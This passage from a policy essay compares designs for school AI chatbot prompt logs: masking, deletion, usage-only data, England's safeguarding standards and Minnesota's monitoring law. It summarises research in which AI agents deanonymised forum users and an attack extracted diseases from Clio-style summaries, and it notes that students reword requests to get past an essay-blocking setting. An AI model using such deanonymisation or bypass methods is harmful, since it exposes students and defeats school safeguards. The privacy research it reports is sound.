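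COPPA is more practical to enforce than FERPA because the FTC can act against one company without affecting any school's budget, but the FTC is slow. Between late December 2021 and January 2022, hackers broke into the systems of Illuminate Education, a school software company, and exposed data on more than 10 million students. The FTC gave final approval to its order against the company on June 5, 2026, more than four years later, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

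Bloomberg Government's *FTC Orders Ed Tech Firm to Secure Data After Student Data Breach* (2025) reports that the FTC's proposed order required Illuminate to delete personal information it didn't need and follow a public retention schedule. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, thought those provisions weren't specific enough to be effective and asked the agency to strengthen them. EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026) says the final order adopts many of the group's recommendations. The order doesn't depend on a student's being under 13, so the approach could protect Dana as well as Theo. But the order came only after the data had leaked, and it applies to one company.

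### Bills and rules in progress

COPPA 2.0, a bill in Congress, would extend children's online privacy protections to teenagers, up to age 16 in the Senate's version. *Children's online privacy looks different this school year, even without COPPA 2.0* (2026), published by Clym, a company that sells privacy software, reported in August that Congress was still debating the bill. If it passed with the Senate's age limit, the vendor holding Dana's prompt would have duties toward her until she turned 17. Whether schools can consent would then matter for most high school students, and a ban on school consent would be much more disruptive than it would be now. A 16-year-old can also reasonably expect some say of her own, which disputes between schools and parents tend to leave out.

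The Education Department's promised FERPA revisions could change more, because they would apply to the school's own copy. In 2024 the department said it intended to clarify when schools can disclose student information to third parties without consent. It could use the revisions to define what counts as direct control over a vendor, say whether an automated alert can justify calling the police, or require schools to log which of their officials open a student's record. A deletion deadline would probably be harder to add by regulation, since the existing rules let schools decide how long to keep most records.

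## Proposals to keep fewer names for less time

Federal law lets schools decide how long to keep most records, so other bodies have proposed limits on prompt logs. Vendors, a university system and a state legislature have tried to hide names, delete text sooner or restrict monitoring, but England's education department has asked for more logging.

### What England asks chatbots to record

England's Department for Education published *Generative AI* (2025), its safety standards for AI products in schools and colleges, in January 2025 and tightened them on January 19, 2026. The standards are guidance, aimed mainly at suppliers. Under them, a chatbot for students must record prompts and responses, and should alert staff when a student looks for harmful content or discloses something that suggests a child protection concern. The supplier must confirm the contact details of the school's designated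 safeguarding lead, the staff member responsible for child protection, before the product goes live.

The department's main reason is safety. Education Secretary Bridget Phillipson cited "the risk of a link between unregulated conversational AI and self-harm" when she announced the changes, according to Education Business' *DfE updates AI safety expectations for schools* (2026). The department also worries that students will lose skills by handing their thinking to a chatbot, or come to depend on it emotionally, so products should report to teachers how often students ask the chatbot to do their work and how long each student uses it.

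Those reports need names, but the department limits what they show. It says teachers should learn how much personal and emotional material each student shares without seeing the material. Products should store only the minimum data needed for monitoring and safeguarding, restrict access to authorized staff and use the data only for those purposes. That rule appears among the standards on emotional development, so a school could argue that it doesn't cover transcripts kept to catch cheating. The department sets no deadline for deleting the data.

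This design gives up little safety, and it sends serious alerts to a child protection specialist, whereas some American districts send them to a police officer. Its weakness is that it treats too many things as warning signs. The department's list of signs of distress includes spikes in night-time use and references to depression or anxiety. A student with an evening job who writes a psychology essay at midnight would show both. The department asks for a graduated response that can start with a link to support, which should keep some of these cases from reaching the safeguarding lead. But a teacher who hears that a student confides heavily in a chatbot will probably ask the student about it, even without having read any of the messages.

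### Masked logs and who holds the key

Securly said that the data behind its analysis of 1.2 million conversations contained no personal information and that it removed students' identities before combining the data. Yet Klein reports that Securly "unmasked" the two students whose self-harm cases it passed to their districts. Both accounts can be true if Securly removes names for its research but keeps them for its alerts. In that case, the masking protects students from people who read the research but not from their own teachers.

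A teacher can open a named student's conversations with Securly's chatbot from a list of students, from a past class session, or by right-clicking the student's thumbnail during a lesson, according to Securly's *Viewing a Student's AI Chat History*. The company's introductory guide, *Welcome*, also describes a menu for reading any user's past conversations, including those with other companies' chatbots.

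Securly also sells a more private arrangement, in which a *Policy Editor* switch called Enhanced Privacy turns off transcripts for administrators and teachers. A separate switch sends conversations to Securly Aware to look for suicidal thoughts. If the two work independently, as they appear to, a district could run live alerts without letting administrators or teachers browse transcripts. Securly doesn't explain whether Enhanced Privacy stops the company from storing transcripts or only hides them.

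Employers face a similar problem with staff who use chatbots. *GenAI Prompt Logging*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a log in which most authorized readers see a sanitized prompt, cut to 2,000 characters. Only superusers and data security administrators can open the original prompt, after acknowledging a warning. A school could divide access the same way, but a warning that the reader can click through is little better than Securly's eye icon.

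A school would do better to give the key that reveals students' names to someone who doesn't read the log than to an IT administrator who can already search it. For safety cases, the key holder could be a counselor, who will have to talk to the student anyway. The software should record each unmasking with a reason, and a third person should check those records regularly, because hiding names doesn't protect students if the key holder approves every request.

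The threshold for linking a student's name to their prompts depends on whether the request starts with a prompt or a name. When a counselor is worried by a prompt and needs to know who wrote it, the standard should be low, perhaps that a trained person has read the prompt and the surrounding conversation and thinks the student may be at risk. A teacher who suspects a particular student of cheating should first have evidence from the assignment, and should then see only that student's conversations about it.

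Masking names could keep many students from being identified over false alarms. Officials in Lawrence dismissed almost two-thirds of about 1,200 alerts. If the text alone had been enough to dismiss them, officials would have handled nearly 800 alerts without learning a name. Some would still have required a name, because a counselor who knows that a student is rehearsing a tragic play can dismiss an alert that a stranger can't.

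The drawback is that a student in danger has to wait if the key holder is asleep on a Sunday night. The software could send the most serious alerts, with names attached, to an on-call counselor, and the school could review each one afterwards. That exception would have to be narrow, or every alert would soon qualify.

Replacing a name with a code also doesn't make free text anonymous. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could identify people from their writing. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, then summarized their posts and removed direct identifiers from the summaries. An agent with web search correctly named 226 users (67%) and wrongly named 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per attempt. The agent also correctly named nine of 33 scientists from partly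 redacted interview transcripts and wrongly named two, though the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

Most teenagers would be harder to identify this way, since they have no LinkedIn profile or published papers. But someone at school who reads the logs has far fewer people to consider, and may need only a minute to work out who typed a prompt. Keeping one code for six months makes this easier because more clues collect under the same code. Changing the codes every month would help, but it would also hide patterns that take longer to appear.

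### Deleting everything after 90 days

Code.org, a nonprofit that provides computer science courses, has an AI Chat Lab where students customize a chatbot and talk to it as part of a lesson. It stores the conversations by name but automatically deletes them after 90 days. Until then, teachers can read the full history of any student in their class, including "clean and flagged student messages" (*About AI Chat Lab*).

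A fixed retention limit is easy to explain to parents and easy to check, and it reduces safety only slightly as long as alerts go out promptly. However, teachers can no longer compare a student's conversations in October with those in March.

A 90-day limit suits the lab because grading a unit takes weeks and the conversations are part of a lesson. A log of ordinary ChatGPT use kept for the same time would hold much more personal material. Students in Securly's data had about ten conversations each in 80 days. At that rate, the log would hold about 11 conversations per student at any time, and anyone with access could still read all of them with the student's name attached.

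Teachers can also easily get around the deadline by copying a conversation before it expires, which Code.org suggests they do if they need it for longer. A district that adopted a 90-day limit would need a rule for those copies, such as keeping them only in the file of a particular grade dispute or safety case.

### Named usage data without conversations

The University of Colorado (CU) keeps students' names but not the text of their prompts. It bought ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for universities, under a three-year, $2 million agreement. Students got access in the fall semester of 2026 after a delay of several months, according to Axios' *CU rolls out ChatGPT amid continuing concerns* (2026).

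According to CU Boulder's *ChatGPT Edu*, the campus collects each user's name, email address, department, dates of activity, number of messages, number of projects created and rank by message volume. The information covers a rolling 90 days. GoGuardian's log also ranks students by how much they use AI, but it lets an administrator click through to the transcripts, which staff at Boulder can't do.

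The university's descriptions of its access to conversations don't quite agree. CU Boulder's *Provost Ann Stevens answers questions on CU system-ChatGPT agreement* (2026) says conversations "cannot be monitored by CU IT". *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Colorado Springs campus (UCCS), says the university keeps the right to audit individual conversations in "isolated and limited cases" and may disclose records for court orders, open-records requests or investigations of possible policy violations. CU Boulder explains that security staff may request specific data from OpenAI for legal or compliance reasons. The university can therefore get some conversations, but nobody on campus can casually look through them.

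Students can also limit how long the text lasts by deleting a chat, which OpenAI then schedules for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security obligations. Jed Brown, a computer science professor at Boulder, told Axios that the university has little control over OpenAI's data practices. Brown also analyzed the contract and found it unclear when the student privacy agreement applies to research that students do with faculty outside class.

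The university gives up any chance of noticing from a student's prompts that the student is in danger. That is easier to defend when students are adults than when they are 13. The usage data can't show who is in danger, and a dean could mistake a high usage rank for a sign of cheating.

### Minnesota's limits on school devices

Minnesota restricts the monitoring itself. Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 69--H.F.No. 2353*, which the governor signed in May 2022, bars public schools and their technology providers from electronically monitoring a school-issued device's location, camera or microphone. It also bars them from monitoring a student's interactions with the device, including keystrokes and web browsing, which plainly covers typing a prompt. The law took effect in the 2022–23 school year, and its provisions are part of *Minnesota Statutes 13.32* (2024). It allows monitoring for six purposes:

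- instruction, technical support or exam proctoring, with advance notice
- carrying out a judicial warrant
- finding a missing or stolen device
- responding to an imminent threat to life or safety
- complying with federal or state law
- taking part in government funding programs such as E-Rate, which discounts schools' internet service

The exception for threats covers a response to a threat, so the school apparently has to know about the threat first. Software that searches every prompt for danger starts before the school knows of one. A district might rely on the E-Rate exception, but that exception covers only what is "necessary", and the FCC doesn't require schools to track individual students.

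A log that shows teachers how students use AI may fit the exception for instruction more easily than a scan for suicide risk, as long as families have notice. The law could then allow a record useful for catching cheating while leaving it unclear whether the scan is legal. Legislators who want to protect both privacy and safety would do better to expressly allow live scanning, provided the software discards whatever it doesn't flag.

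The notice rule is the law's best feature. After a school accesses a device because of an imminent threat, it has 72 hours to give the student or a parent a written description of the threat and of what it accessed. If the notice would itself create an imminent threat, the 72 hours start when that threat ends. Because the school may notify the student instead of a parent, it can follow the rule without outing the student to their parents. Families also learn of a false alarm while the record still exists and they can challenge it. But the rule doesn't cover access under the law's other exceptions, so a district that scans prompts under the E-Rate exception doesn't have to give this notice.

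Minnesota doesn't set a retention period for prompts while a contract lasts. A technology provider must destroy or return student data within 90 days after its contract expires, unless the parties reasonably expect to renew. Colleges are exempt from both the device limits and the vendor rules.

### Summaries that leave individuals out

A district that only wants to know how students use AI doesn't need to read anyone's transcript. *Clio* (2024), a paper from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, describes one alternative. An AI model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions and drops any group below a minimum size, such as 50 conversations. A larger model writes a title and a two-sentence summary for each remaining group, and another model scores the summaries for privacy.

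Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In 2026 it let teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study about 250,000 conversations each without seeing any of them, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Privacy researchers at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results. They identified nobody, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project (*Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”*, 2026).

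The system did worse in a harder test. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports an attack on the researchers' own copy of the system, using 100 invented medical conversations mixed with 1,000 real ones from a public dataset. The attacker could add conversations to the pool and knew each target's age, gender and one symptom. Guessing from those facts alone gave the right disease 22% of the time. With the summaries, the attacker was right for 39% of targets when the system ran on Claude models and 81% when it ran on Qwen, another family of models. A more cautious attacker, who guessed only when a summary revealed the disease, guessed for 17% of targets on the Claude version and was right every time. The automated privacy check failed to catch major leaks.

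Larger pools were safer, but even among 100,000 conversations, the attack on the Claude version exposed 2% of targets when the attacker knew five symptoms. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the reward, because outsiders don't know which dates a study will cover and their conversations would have to get through random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that opening the system to outside researchers gives more people the knowledge and motive to attack it.

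A school would have less of the protection that Anthropic relies on, because its pool of conversations is small, it might analyze all of them, and classmates know one another's ages, illnesses and habits. Few teenagers would go to this trouble, but a district shouldn't assume that summaries it presents at a public board meeting reveal nothing about anyone.

*Urania* (2025) offers a stronger guarantee based on differential privacy, which adds carefully measured randomness so that including or removing one person's data barely changes the odds of any published result. In the standard definition, the probability of a result with the data is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means more privacy. Unlike Anthropic's safeguards, this guarantee doesn't depend on an AI model following instructions. The randomness distorts results from small datasets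 more, so a single school would probably learn only about its students' most common uses of AI.

Even without added randomness, a minimum group size removes rare topics from a summary. The districts in Securly's data averaged about 912 conversations and 18 flagged prompts each over 80 days. With a minimum group size of 50, a summary for an average district would leave out self-harm. That protects the students concerned, but the district still needs some other way to find them.

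Summaries can also exaggerate. Anthropic warns that its system tends to "assume the worst", and that asking it what is wrong with each conversation will produce an answer even when nothing is wrong. A district that asked how students were misusing AI would receive a list of misuses even if they had behaved well.

### Two prompts under the five designs

Suppose Dana tells a chatbot on Sunday night that she has been thinking about hurting herself. In a separate conversation, she asks it for a finished essay on *Hamlet*. The table shows what would happen if the chatbot used each design. For the masked log, it assumes the rules suggested above, with live alerts on.

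| Design | Dana's message about hurting herself | Dana's request for an essay |
|---|---|---|
| England's standards | The chatbot directs her to human help and alerts the safeguarding lead | The chatbot offers hints first, and her teacher gets a report on such requests |
| Masked log | A counselor reads the text and unmasks it | It stays under a code unless her teacher has evidence about that essay |
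| 90-day deletion | Her teacher can read it by name until it expires | Her teacher can read it by name until it expires |
| Usage data only | The school sees a higher message count | The school sees a higher message count |
| Minnesota's law | The school may look once it knows of an imminent threat, and must then notify Dana or a parent | Her teacher may look for instructional reasons, with advance notice |

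Only England's standards and the masked log would reliably bring Dana's first message to an adult's attention that night. A deletion deadline must be paired with an alert. Kira Learning, which sells an AI tutor, has an alert that tells the class teacher who the student is and what was said, according to its *AI Companion*. The teacher may know Dana well, and in many states must report suspected abuse or signs that a student may be suicidal, but may not see the message until Monday morning.

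An investigation into a suspicious essay can wait, since nobody is in danger while a teacher looks for evidence. A school can also prevent this kind of cheating without recording it by name. Under England's standards, a chatbot should give a full solution only after a student has made a real attempt, and Securly has a setting that stops its chatbot from writing essays. Securly admits that students can sometimes get around the setting by rewording the request, and suggests checking a student's history if staff suspect misuse. If Dana uses her phone instead, her teacher will have to read the essay and ask her about it.
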